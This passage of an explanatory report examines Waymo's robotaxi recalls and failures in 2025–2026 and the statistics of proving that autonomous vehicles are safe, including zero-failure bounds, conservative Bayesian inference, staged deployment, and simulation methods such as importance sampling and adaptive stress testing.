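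The repair could end the problem only if this interaction was the main cause, which now looks doubtful. In November 2026, NHTSA began reviewing whether the repair had worked. The Straits Times reported in *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had updated every car. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March 2026.

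NHTSA has not yet determined what caused the later incidents, but human error may have contributed to at least one. *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*, a summary by the news aggregator Head Topics, describes a car that stopped behind a school bus in January 2026 and then drove on after a remote worker wrongly confirmed that no children were present. Changing the software's priorities would not prevent a mistake like the worker's.

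In the recall over hand signals, the car also failed to use information it already had. On May 8, 2026, a Waymo car stopped at a junction when an officer signaled it to. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, crossing traffic then hid the officer and the junction looked clear. The car rolled forward and hit a vehicle coming out from behind a large obstruction.

A human driver would have remembered the officer. Uber's software in Tempe had a similar weakness. It discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions whenever it reclassified her. Waymo finished updating its cars for hand signals on November 6, two weeks before it announced the recall.

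### Conditions that strike a whole fleet

When a power cut knocked out San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, Waymo already had a rule for dead signals, but so many of its cars stopped that its remote staff couldn't keep up. A test with one car at one dark junction would not have revealed that problem.

Suppose that 1,000 cars each need remote help once every 100 hours, for three minutes at a time. The staff get ten calls an hour and seldom have more than two in progress. If every traffic light then goes dark for an hour and each car needs help every ten minutes, the staff get 6,000 calls, with 300 in progress at any moment. That hour adds only about 7% to the year's calls, so it barely changes the yearly average, but it would overwhelm a team of three.

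The failures can also harm people outside the cars. Head Topics reports that stalled Waymo cars held up one emergency vehicle for 40 minutes during the blackout.

Cars that run the same software tend to make the same mistakes. Human drivers differ in eyesight, caution and knowledge of the road, so one driver's error at a confusing lane closure is weak evidence that the next driver will make the same one. If one Waymo car misreads a closure, others probably will too until somebody intervenes. The five entries in Phoenix on April 19 and the seven in the Bay Area on May 18 fit this pattern.

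### Repairs that depend on predicting the condition

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross but drove in at reduced speed. Waymo states in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the defect was that its cars might slow for such water on faster roads but not stop. More training in recognising floods would not have helped, because the car had already detected the water.

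Waymo's interim repair, made the same day, used weather controls and map changes to keep the cars away from places and times with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. In effect, Waymo narrowed the operational design domain (ODD) without changing how the cars responded to water.

This repair works only if the company can predict where water will collect, and it did not cover slower roads. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo was still developing a final remedy when it filed the recall that month.

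### Why the construction problem came back

The freeway incidents are the best record of a repair that failed. The dates in this table up to June come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo updated on July 2.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | Cars pass ramp closure signs and enter planned roadworks in Phoenix six times |
| From April 20 | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has improved how it handles closures |
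| May 18 | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the Bay Area |
| May 19 | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| June 17 | Waymo files a recall of 3,871 vehicles |
| June 25 | Waymo begins returning to freeways with new software |
| October 1 to November 6 | Cars enter closed freeway lanes in eight incidents |
| November 9 | Three more incidents |
| November 11 | California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) bars Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways |
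| November 19 | Waymo files recalls over closed lanes and hand signals |

Press accounts differ on some details. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* puts the return to freeways in July, perhaps because Waymo phased it in. According to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, the DMV cited three cars that entered roadworks on November 5, so these can't be the three incidents that Waymo's filing dates to November 9. The DMV also cited a car that tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles on November 6 while they were slowing traffic.

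Waymo's response in April focused on freeway closures like those its cars had missed in Phoenix. In the Bay Area, the cars drove between cones from an open lane into a closed one. Waymo said its software had failed to recognise the roadworks, had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. If the software's priorities were part of the cause, better information about closed ramps would not have corrected them.

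The broader June software repair improved recognition of construction zones and gave them higher priority. It also made a car slow down and respond better to emergency vehicles when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone. Waymo found better ways to identify planned roadworks in advance and let remote staff help more if a car entered a zone.

Much of this still depended on the car recognising where it was. A car that mistook a closed lane for an open one would not slow down, because it would not detect that it might be in a construction zone. The improved response to emergency vehicles also depended on this recognition. On November 6, the police were holding back traffic with their own vehicles, so there may have been no construction zone for the car to detect.

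Waymo has not published a cause for the autumn incidents. It attributes them to "unusual circumstances", in the words of The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The new recall concerns closed lanes rather than construction zones, which suggests that Waymo defined the problem too narrowly in its June repair. This recall also covers Waymo's sixth-generation driving system, while the June recall covered only the fifth.

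Waymo's cars had 11 incidents in the 40 days from October 1 to November 9, but press accounts of the filing mention none in the 14 weeks between June 25 and October 1. At the same rate, the cars would have had about 27 incidents in those 14 weeks. Either the filing leaves out earlier incidents or something changed around October.

New software could have brought the problem back, as it did with the school buses, or the cars could have encountered more or different roadworks. Waymo expanded its California service area in August. Its fleet also grew, so we can't tell from the number of incidents alone whether a car was more or less likely to enter a closed lane than in the spring.

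Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the 11 incidents, but that doesn't show that the cars would have avoided a worker standing in the lane. In an account from May, passenger Elliot Slade told CBS News that his robotaxi sped up in a construction zone, with police lights in the distance, and that he thought he and his fiancée were going to die.

The DMV judged that repeated entries into active work zones made the freeway service an "imminent hazard". Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips across the US. By November 30, it still had no other remedy for closed lanes. Staying off freeways prevents the failure without requiring the car to recognise a closure, but the driverless fleet no longer encounters the conditions Waymo needs to learn about. The company plans to continue freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel.

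### Which conditions could Waymo have foreseen?

Waymo could have foreseen nearly all of these conditions. School buses run every school day, and road authorities had planned the Phoenix closures. Any city should expect power cuts and floods eventually, even though their exact timing is hard to predict. CBS News reports that Waymo's cars also disrupted traffic during San Francisco's Fourth of July fireworks, a scheduled annual event.

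Conditions that are rare for one car can occur often across a large fleet. If a car encounters a closed freeway lane on one trip in 10,000, a fleet the size of Waymo's will encounter about 50 a week.

Drivers meet thousands of unusual conditions, and whichever one leads to a failure will look obvious in hindsight. It is fairer to ask whether anyone had identified the condition beforehand. Kreitmann named both freeway roadworks and police activity when Waymo launched its freeway service.

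Engineers can identify a condition much more easily than they can predict how a car will respond to it. Waymo had written a rule for dead traffic signals, its car detected the floodwater, and its software was supposed to stop for school buses. The towed pickup and the hidden officer were closer to real surprises, because each required several ordinary things to happen together. In most of the other cases, engineers knew about the condition but wrongly believed the car, or the people supporting it, could handle that condition.

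## How much operation without failure shows that a system is safe?

Driving without failures is evidence that a car can handle the conditions it was driven in, and statisticians can calculate how strong that evidence is. Showing that a failure is rare takes more driving the rarer it is, and for fatal crashes the distance needed is very long.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a car has a constant failure rate of r per mile. Its chance of getting through one mile without failing is 1 − r, and its chance of getting through n miles is 1 − r multiplied by itself n times. When r is small, that is almost exactly

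P(no failure in n miles) = e^(−rn)

For 95% confidence, the distance has to be long enough that a car with failure rate r would have only a 5% chance of a clean record. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 0.05 gives rn = ln 20, or about 3.0, so

n = 3.0 / r

A customer of the invented car service who has taken 1,000 trips without a failure can therefore rule out only failure rates above 3 in 1,000. The true rate is about 270 times lower.

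The 95% means that a car with a failure rate at or above the one in question has at most a 5% chance of passing the test. It is not the chance that a car that passed is safe, which also depends on how likely the car was to be safe before the test.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND Corporation, 2016) applied the bound to self-driving cars. In 2013, US traffic crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a fleet would have to drive 3.0 ÷ 0.0000000109 miles, or about 275 million miles, without a death. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph.

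Many cars that are safer than the average driver would fail a test that required 275 million miles without a death. A car as safe as the average driver has a 5% chance of passing. The chance is 22% for a car twice as safe and 74% for a car ten times as safe.

Aviation engineers met the same problem earlier. Musa's target for failures that could kill hundreds of people was one per billion hours, so a test would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once would still take more than three centuries. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that statistical methods could not establish the reliability that life-critical software needs. They reached the same conclusion for fault-tolerant software, which is designed to keep working when part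 of it fails.

Littlewood and Strigini argued in the same year that testing alone could not confirm "ultra-high" dependability. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing but recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) draws the lesson from that period that anyone who wants substantial confidence has to get part of it from something other than safe operation.

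### Showing that a car is better than human drivers

Companies usually claim that their cars are safer than human drivers, which is harder to show than that the cars are no less safe. Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a car that causes 20% fewer deaths than human drivers would have to drive to prove that it is safer.

| Distance | Expected deaths at the human rate | Expected deaths with the safer car |
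|---|---|---|
| 275 million miles | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| 5 billion miles | 54 | 43 |
| 11.3 billion miles | 124 | 99 |

In 275 million miles, a car that is 20% safer would prevent about half a death, which is too small a difference to distinguish from chance. A count of rare events typically varies by about its square root, so a fleet expected to have 43 deaths may easily have 37 or 50. At 5 billion miles, the expected difference of 11 deaths is just large enough to be statistically significant, but a car that is 20% safer would show a significant difference only half the time. Raising that chance to 80% takes more than 11 billion miles. For a car that is only 5% safer, Kalra and Paddock put the distance at 215 billion miles.

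Showing an improvement takes much less driving when the event is more frequent. The same 20% improvement would take 161 million miles to show for reported injuries and 65 million for reported crashes. Large improvements also take fewer miles to show than small ones.

The safety of human driving also changes over time. The US traffic death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. If that decline continued, a fleet shown after decades of driving to be 20% safer than the drivers of 2013 might be less safe than human drivers at that time.

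Kalra and Paddock assumed a fleet of 100 cars, larger than any at the time. Waymo (2026) said in a June blog post that its cars drive more than 4 million miles a week. At that rate, a fleet would cover 275 million miles in about 16 months, but 11.3 billion miles would take 54 years. Waymo collects those miles while carrying the public, so it gets the evidence after it has decided to deploy.

### What the bound assumes

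The zero-failure bound holds only if the software and driving conditions stay the same, failures are independent, and somebody records every failure. Driverless fleets violate all of these assumptions to some degree.

Suppose a company's cars drive 4 million miles a week and it replaces their software every six weeks, so each version covers 24 million miles. If nobody dies, the company can show only that the version's death rate is below 12.5 per 100 million miles, which is more than 11 times the human rate. Pooling the miles from several versions gives a much tighter bound, but that bound is valid only if the newest version is no worse than the others. A new version can be worse in some way, as when Waymo's cars began driving past school buses after an August 2025 update.

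A company might instead point to a falling failure rate. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, fitted several trend models to 51 months of Waymo's tests in California, during which human drivers took control 528 times. The better models predicted a median of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next takeover. The researchers consider such forecasts useful for planning tests but not for judging safety. Even if a model has predicted past failures well, the latest software change may have sharply raised the failure rate, and the data won't show this until the next failure.

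Changing conditions matter most for failures that occur in rare conditions. If a condition makes up 0.1% of miles, then 275 million miles of driving include only 275,000 miles of it. With no deaths in those miles, the zero-failure bound for the condition is one death per 92,000 miles, a thousand times weaker than the bound for driving as a whole. A car with half that death rate in the condition would have a 22% chance of causing no deaths over those 275,000 miles. If that car then moved to a place where the condition made up 10% of miles, its overall death rate would be about 50 times the human rate.

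Failures also tend to come in clusters, as when a power cut stopped many of Waymo's cars at once. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses a model in which one failure can make the next more likely. A system that fails on average once in 1,000 uses has about a 5% chance of completing a 3,000-use test without failure if its failures are independent, and a higher chance if they cluster. A test without failures is therefore weaker evidence of safety when failures cluster.

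| Chance that a failure follows a failure | Chance of no failures in 3,000 uses |
|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent failures) | 5% |
| 90% | 74% |
| 99% | 97% |

All three systems have the same failure rate. In the second, failures arrive in runs of about ten, so the runs are about ten times rarer than single failures would be, and a test is likely to miss them. An assessor who assumed that failures were independent would still claim 95% confidence after a test with no failures. Salako and Zhao recommend that assessors quantify their doubts about independence and include them in the calculation, since even a small doubt can matter a lot when a test finds no failures.

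Missing records weaken the bound more predictably. If a company detects only half of its failures, it needs twice as many miles for the same confidence. Detecting failures can take a lot of work. Salako and Muhammad point out that when a safety monitor makes a car brake and no accident follows, the safe outcome doesn't show that the car needed to brake. Analysts have to estimate what would have happened without the braking.

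### Combining driving with earlier evidence

Assessors usually have some evidence about a system's safety before they test it, such as simulation results, a verified emergency-stop system or experience with similar cars. Bayesian inference combines this evidence with the test results. The assessor gives each possible failure rate a probability, called a prior, and then raises or lowers it according to how likely the test results would be at that rate.

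When a system has had few or no failures, a Bayesian estimate of its safety depends heavily on the prior, and hardly anyone can justify a probability for every possible failure rate. Many analysts choose a mathematically convenient prior, which may make the estimate more optimistic than they intended. In conservative Bayesian inference, assessors state only the beliefs they can defend, and the estimate is based on the worst case consistent with those beliefs.

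*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) describes a case in which engineers aim to build a self-driving car with a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers. Before road testing, an assessor is 90% confident that they have achieved this goal. She has no view on how far below the goal the rate might be, or how far above it if they have missed. Infinitely many priors fit that belief. The method finds the one that gives the least support to the claim she wants to make, which in this case is that the car is at least as safe as a human driver.

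If nobody has died, the worst prior has only two possible death rates. It puts the whole 90% exactly at the goal, because an even safer car would explain the clean record better and so give her more confidence. It puts the remaining 10% just above the human rate. An unsafe car there is the hardest to expose, since a far more dangerous one would probably have killed somebody during the test. Her confidence after n miles without a death is then at least

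confidence = θe^(−gn) / (θe^(−gn) + (1 − θ)e^(−hn))

where θ is her prior confidence, g is the goal and h is the human death rate. Setting the confidence to 95% and solving for n gives the distance required.

| Prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer than people | Miles without a death for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
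| 95% | none |

The 10% and 90% rows are Zhao and colleagues' examples, and the others follow from their formula. An assessor with 50% prior confidence needs almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated. An assessor with 95% prior confidence needs no driving, because she is already more confident than she needs to be.

The method reduces the miles needed only if the assessor can justify her prior. Being 90% confident that a car is 100 times safer than people is a much stronger claim than the one it helps to prove. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from simple safety systems that can stop the car without machine learning, since engineers can verify those by conventional methods. But such a system would not have helped Waymo's cars in the San Francisco blackout, because the failure there was that the cars stopped. In their 2019 paper, Zhao and colleagues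 described justifying strong enough priors as an unsolved problem.

A single death would also undo much of the benefit. Suppose the assessor with 90% prior confidence wants to claim a death rate below 4.12 per billion miles, a little over a third of the human rate. By the formula, she needs about 186 million miles without a death. If one person dies, she needs 3.9 billion miles, compared with about 1 billion under two standard priors. Her confidence came mostly from believing that the car was 100 times safer than people, and a death is strong evidence against that.

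Being cautious is difficult because the worst prior for one question may not be the worst for another. If an assessor finds the worst prior for the claim that a car meets a safety target and reuses it to estimate the car's average failure rate, the estimate will be too optimistic. Salako and Muhammad's result about coarse failure logs, described earlier, also shows that people who try to be careful can end up overconfident.

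### Moving to a new city or a new version

Zhao and colleagues extend the method to a car that has driven 69 million miles without a death in one city and then moves to another. The distance it must drive in the second city to show that it is safe depends on how sure the assessor is that the car will be at least as safe there as in the first.

| Confidence that the second city is no more dangerous for the car | Further miles needed without a death |
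|---|---|
| 100% | none |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

If the assessor is only 80% confident that the car is no worse in the second city than in the first, she needs to see more driving there than she did in the first city, where she had a strong prior about the car. The same figures apply when the company changes the software instead of the city.

Driving more miles in the first city helps only up to a point. A clean record there could mean that the car is safe in both cities, or that it is extremely safe in the first and unsafe in the second. Further driving in the first city can't show which is true, and a very long clean record there can even raise the number of miles needed in the second.

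*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives a smaller-scale example in which a system moves to a setting where adverse scenarios make up 9% of the total instead of 14%, and handles 200 scenarios there without failing. An assessor with no record from the old setting can have 84.4% confidence that the system meets its target. A record of 1,000 scenarios without a failure in the old setting raises this to only about 89.9%, and a longer record has little further effect. Scenarios in the new setting count for more, even though the new conditions are easier.

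### Staged deployment

Companies that can't prove a car safe before releasing it usually start on a small scale and expand if nothing goes wrong. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes the circular problem they face, in which only large-scale use can settle how safe a car is, but uncertainty about its safety is a reason not to begin such use. The paper proposes basing the decision to deploy on a combination of testing, engineering rigor, safety culture and feedback after release.

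Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, base staged deployment on a statistical argument. They use conservative Bayesian inference to put an upper bound on the probability of an accident during the next stage, rather than trying to prove a very low failure rate at the start. The operator expands deployment as the record of safe operation grows.

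A simplified example shows how this can work. An assessor is 90% confident that a car will never cause a serious crash, and has no idea how often it will crash if she is wrong. The car then drives a million miles without one. The most pessimistic prior that fits her belief gives these limits:

| Length of the next stage | Highest chance of a serious crash |
|---|---|
| 100,000 miles | 0.4% |
| 1 million miles | 2.6% |
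| 10 million miles | 7.3% |

A very dangerous car would probably have crashed in the first million miles, and a fairly safe one probably won't crash in a short next stage, so only cars in between pose much risk. After 10 million miles without a crash, the upper limit on the risk for the next million falls to 0.4%. The operator can therefore lengthen each stage in proportion to the crash-free miles already driven without raising the risk per stage.

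The first stage has no earlier record to draw on, and its risk could be as high as 10%. An operator can lower that risk with a trained driver on board or a very short trial, but the people who share the road haven't agreed to take part. The limits also assume that each stage resembles the last. Waymo's move onto freeways brought a new kind of driving as well as more miles, so its record on city streets was much weaker evidence of how safe it would be there.

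### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, using police records and excluding freeways. The counts below are calculated from its published rates and percentages.

| Crashes | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |
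| Airbag opened in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | about 1,020 | about 180 | 82% |

Chance can't explain the gap between Waymo's count of 3 and the human benchmark of 58. Under the same driving conditions, a count of 3 is consistent with a long-run average of about 0.6 to 8.8. Even an average of 8.8 would be 85% below the benchmark, and the benchmark would have to be more than six times too high for Waymo's cars to be no better than human drivers.

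Waymo's choices could still bias the comparison by smaller amounts, in both directions. Police never learn of many crashes involving human drivers, and Waymo adjusts for this only in its figure for crashes with any injury, so the human benchmark for serious crashes is probably too low. Waymo's cars also sometimes travel empty, which makes injuries less likely. But airbags deploy in empty cars too, and the reduction in crashes where an airbag deploys is also large.

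The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, as well as old cars. Waymo's safety advantage over a sober, attentive person in a new car may therefore be smaller, though Waymo says that nobody has the mileage data for a proper comparison. Insurance data allow a partial comparison. In a study of 25 million miles with the insurer Swiss Re, still under peer review when Waymo described it, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving recent models.

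The benefit varies with the type of crash. Waymo's cars were in 15 injury crashes at junctions, compared with the 404 that human drivers would have had. They were in 88 rear-end crashes with injuries, compared with 169 for human drivers. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so these figures include cases in which somebody else drove into its car.

The analysis builds on three peer-reviewed journal papers. The latest covers 56.7 million miles, so about four-fifths of the driving in the analysis came later. Waymo publishes the underlying data so that others can check them. Carol Flannagan, a professor at the University of Michigan's transportation research institute, said that the consistency of the results across locations supported the conclusions. Waymo chose to quote her, so her comment is weaker evidence than an independent reanalysis would be.

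Waymo pools data from every software version, so the 95% is an average over the fleet's whole history. About a fifth of the miles date from April to June 2026. In late November the published figures still ended in June, before the autumn incidents that led to Waymo's latest recalls.

### Deaths, freeways and new cities

Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of fatal crashes. The serious category includes deaths, so at most about three of the crashes Waymo counts were fatal. The count could omit a fatal crash if Waymo is still waiting for the police report.

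Even a record with no deaths would show little. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would cause about 3.0 deaths in the 271.3 million miles that Waymo drove. With no deaths, the confidence that Waymo's death rate was below the national average would be just under 95%. That average includes freeways and rural roads, where Waymo did little or none of this driving. Waymo agrees that it doesn't yet have enough miles to compare death rates.

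Fewer serious injuries probably mean fewer deaths, because many crashes cause both. Waymo also simulated its software in reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The simulated car avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But people had caused all of those crashes, so the simulations can't show how often a driverless car would kill somebody through a mistake that people seldom make, such as driving into a closed lane at full speed.

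The comparison leaves out freeways because Waymo had driven too few miles on them. The 95% reduction and its confidence interval therefore do not apply to the freeways from which California barred Waymo's driverless cars in November 2026.

The evidence varies a great deal between cities. The last column of this table gives the chance that human drivers would have done at least as well as Waymo by luck.

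| Area | Serious crashes expected at the human rate | Waymo | Chance of a result this good at the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | about 33 | 2 | far below 0.1% |
| Los Angeles | about 10 | 0 | below 0.1% |
| Phoenix | about 9.5 | 1 | below 0.1% |
| Austin | about 3.6 | 0 | about 3% |
| Atlanta | about 1.9 | 0 | about 15% |

Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in each of Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. This is strong evidence in Los Angeles, but in Atlanta human drivers would have had no serious crashes over the same distance about one time in seven. For more common crashes, Waymo had driven far enough in Atlanta by March to show a statistically significant reduction.

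Good results in five areas are some reason to expect good results in a sixth, especially if it has similar roads and weather. If human drivers in the sixth area had the average rate of 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, Waymo would need about 14 million miles there without one to show with 95% confidence that its cars did better than they did. It would need more in a city where people drive more safely. None of the five areas gets much snow, so the 271 million miles include hardly any driving in it and provide little evidence about how safe the cars would be in a city with long winters.

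## Can targeted testing find rare failures before use does?

Engineers can create a rare condition on a test track or in a simulator and run it thousands of times, instead of waiting for it to occur in routine use. More driving in Phoenix, for example, won't show how Waymo's cars handle snow.

Targeted testing can find a failure or estimate how often it will happen in use, and a method can do one well and the other badly. Suppose a tester programs an oncoming truck to swerve into a car's path at the last moment. Almost any car will crash, so the tester has found a failure but learned nothing about how often trucks swerve like this.

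*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) points out that software engineers have long separated debug testing from acceptance testing. Debug testing looks for defects to fix and usually ignores the operational profile, which is how often each condition occurs in use. Acceptance testing needs that profile because it estimates reliability.

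An IBM study of large software systems found that more than 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each of which caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Each bug adds so little to the failure rate that a team can fix hundreds of them and barely change it.

### Importance sampling

The simplest way to estimate a failure rate in a simulator is to copy ordinary traffic, run it many times and count the failures. A count of rare events varies by about its square root, so engineers need about 100 failures for a standard error of 10%. In general,

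runs needed ≈ 1 / (p × e²)

where p is the chance of a failure in one run and e is the relative error they will accept. For a one-in-a-million failure and a 10% error, that comes to 100 million runs.

Importance sampling needs far fewer. Engineers skew the tests so that failures happen more often, then correct for the skew by giving each run a weight:

weight = chance of this run in ordinary traffic ÷ chance of this run in the tests

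estimated failure rate = total weight of the failed runs ÷ number of runs

Suppose a car fails when the vehicle ahead brakes hard in low sun. Engineers make this situation 10,000 times as common in tests, so the car fails once in 100 runs.

| | Ordinary traffic | Skewed tests |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 100,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Failures seen | about 100 | about 100 |
| Weight of each failure | 1 | 0.0001 |
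| Estimated failure rate | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The saving depends on three conditions. Engineers must know how common each situation is in real traffic. If hard braking in low sun is ten times as common as they assumed, their estimate of how often the car fails in that situation will be ten times too low. The simulated car must also fail when the real one would. Finally, the failures should have roughly equal weights, or a few with large weights will dominate the result.

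The tests must also include every kind of situation that can cause a failure, often enough for some of the failures to appear. Suppose the same car also fails near stopped buses, four times in a million runs of ordinary traffic, which brings its true failure rate to five in a million. The engineers don't suspect a problem with buses, and they have filled their tests with sun and hard braking, which makes bus failures 1,000 times rarer in the tests than in ordinary traffic. In 10,000 test runs, they have about a 1 in 25,000 chance of seeing even one.

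They will almost certainly report a failure rate of one in a million, with an error margin of 10%, when the true rate is five times as high. The margin doesn't account for the failures they missed, because they calculated it from the ones they saw. If they did see a bus failure, it would have a weight of 1,000 and raise their estimate to one failure in ten runs. Nearly every estimate would be much too low, even though the method is unbiased in the statistical sense that its estimates would average out to the true rate over endless repetitions.

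Adding some ordinary traffic to the tests stops any one failure from having such a large weight, but it does little to reveal the missing failures. A thousand ordinary runs would have only a 0.4% chance of including a bus failure.

### A simulated stretch of Interstate 80

In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) applied importance sampling to complete driving systems. They simulated a test car and five other vehicles on about 2 km of Interstate 80 in Emeryville, California. The other drivers' behaviour came from models trained to imitate drivers in videos of highway traffic. They counted a run as dangerous if the time to a collision fell below a threshold.

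The researchers skewed the tests by running a batch of simulations, picking out the most dangerous 1%, shifting the starting positions, speeds and driving styles towards the ones in those runs, and repeating the process. The resulting traffic boxed in the test car, and the vehicles behind it went about 20% faster.

For a car that relied mainly on laser sensors, they got these results at the strictest threshold:

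| Method | Runs | Dangerous runs per million | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | 1,300,000 | 12.4 | 3.1 |
| Ordinary traffic | 100,000 | 20 | 14.1 |
| Skewed traffic | 100,000 | 19.8 | 8.9 |

The 100,000 ordinary runs contained only two dangerous ones. Skewing the traffic cut the standard error by about 37%, a reduction that would otherwise take 2.5 times as many ordinary runs. Across all their experiments, O'Kelly and colleagues found 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs with skewed traffic. That is useful, but far smaller than the 10,000-fold increase in the invented example. Each run had about 500 adjustable quantities, and the researchers had to limit how far they shifted them to keep the drivers realistic and the weights stable.

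Learning how to skew the traffic also took 500,000 runs. If those runs are included, plain simulation would have given a more precise answer at this threshold with the same total number of runs. Skewing the traffic compares better if engineers can reuse what they learned. For a second car, which drove by camera, the researchers used only 20,000 runs for learning.

The estimates give some reason for concern that the skewed method missed some dangerous situations, which would make its estimates too low. The paper compares the two methods at eight thresholds across both cars, and the skewed estimate is lower at seven of them, twice by about 2.5 standard errors. The thresholds overlap, so the eight results are not independent, and chance may explain the pattern.

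O'Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that their probability estimate is meaningful only if the model of ordinary traffic is accurate. They argue that the method can still find dangerous situations when the model is wrong, so an engineer can trust the list of failures more than the estimate.

### Searching for the most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely way a system could fail, rather than estimating how often it fails. An algorithm controls whatever the system can't, such as the wind or the movements of other vehicles, and learns by trial and error which choices lead to a failure. It gets a reward for causing a failure, a penalty for runs without one that grows with how far they were from failure, and a further reward for choosing likely events. The reward for likely events discourages it from steering a truck into the car. In *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity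 Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021), the simulator has to output only whether a failure occurred and how likely each step was, so the tester doesn't need to know how the driving software works.

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration was developing it to replace a system called TCAS. The researchers searched 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft and found a near mid-air collision in 18 of them. In one, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a pilot took to respond to the first instruction. The pilot then began climbing from below the other aircraft, and an instruction to reverse came too late.

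Engineers can act on a finding like this, and Lee and colleagues passed theirs to the developers. But the researchers had chosen encounters likely to end in a near collision and then searched for one, so the 18% is not a collision rate. The search also can't show that the other 82 encounters were safe, because the algorithm may have missed a failure.

To estimate rates, MIT Lincoln Laboratory ran separate simulations without a search. Lee and colleagues reproduce the results for a version of ACAS X:

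| Simulated encounters | Near collisions per 10,000, TCAS | Near collisions per 10,000, ACAS X |
|---|---|---|
| 5,956,128 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| 75,173,906 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| 100,000 | 411 | 187 |

ACAS X failed less often than TCAS in all three sets, but its failure rate varied more than a hundredfold between them. The sets contained different mixes of encounters, and simulation cannot show which mix is closest to real air traffic. The conclusion that ACAS X is safer than TCAS depends much less on the choice of set than either system's failure rate does.

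Lee and colleagues also adapted the search to find situations where a new system fails and an older one doesn't. This could be used to test software updates like the one that made Waymo's cars drive past school buses, if the simulator included buses and counted passing them as a failure.

### Learned hostile traffic

The largest reported reduction in testing comes from Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. They trained the vehicles around a test car to drive normally most of the time and to make a hostile move, such as cutting in, only at chosen moments. Most driving contains nothing dangerous to learn from, so in one training exercise they discarded 99.3% of the time steps and kept the critical ones.

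In the basic experiment, each test was 400 metres of driving on a simulated two-lane highway. The car crashed about once in 6.3 million tests in ordinary traffic and once in 312 in hostile traffic. Estimating the crash rate to within 30% took 190 million ordinary tests but only about 91,000 hostile ones, about 2,100 times fewer. Crashes were 20,000 times as common in hostile traffic, so about 9,000 tests would have been enough if every crash had carried the same weight. Most of the additional tests were needed because the weights were uneven.

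Feng and colleagues also tried a simpler way to train the traffic, using data from the hostile moves it was learning to make. The crash rate rose substantially during training, but the resulting tests underestimated how often the car would crash in ordinary traffic.

The researchers could detect this because they could compare it with an ordinary estimate from hundreds of millions of simulated tests. Engineers who use importance sampling because they can't run that many tests don't have that comparison. The researchers did find that traffic trained against one driving system gave accurate estimates for another without retraining, which suggests that a software update wouldn't necessarily make the tests useless. If an update created an unrelated kind of failure, though, that failure would be harder to catch.

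The researchers call their estimates unbiased, meaning that the results match simulated ordinary traffic, not necessarily real roads. To make the tests more realistic, they put a real car on two test tracks and fed it virtual traffic. Feng told Michigan Engineering (2023) that the approach could also help validate medical robots and aerospace systems, though the experiments were on cars.

### Scenario catalogues

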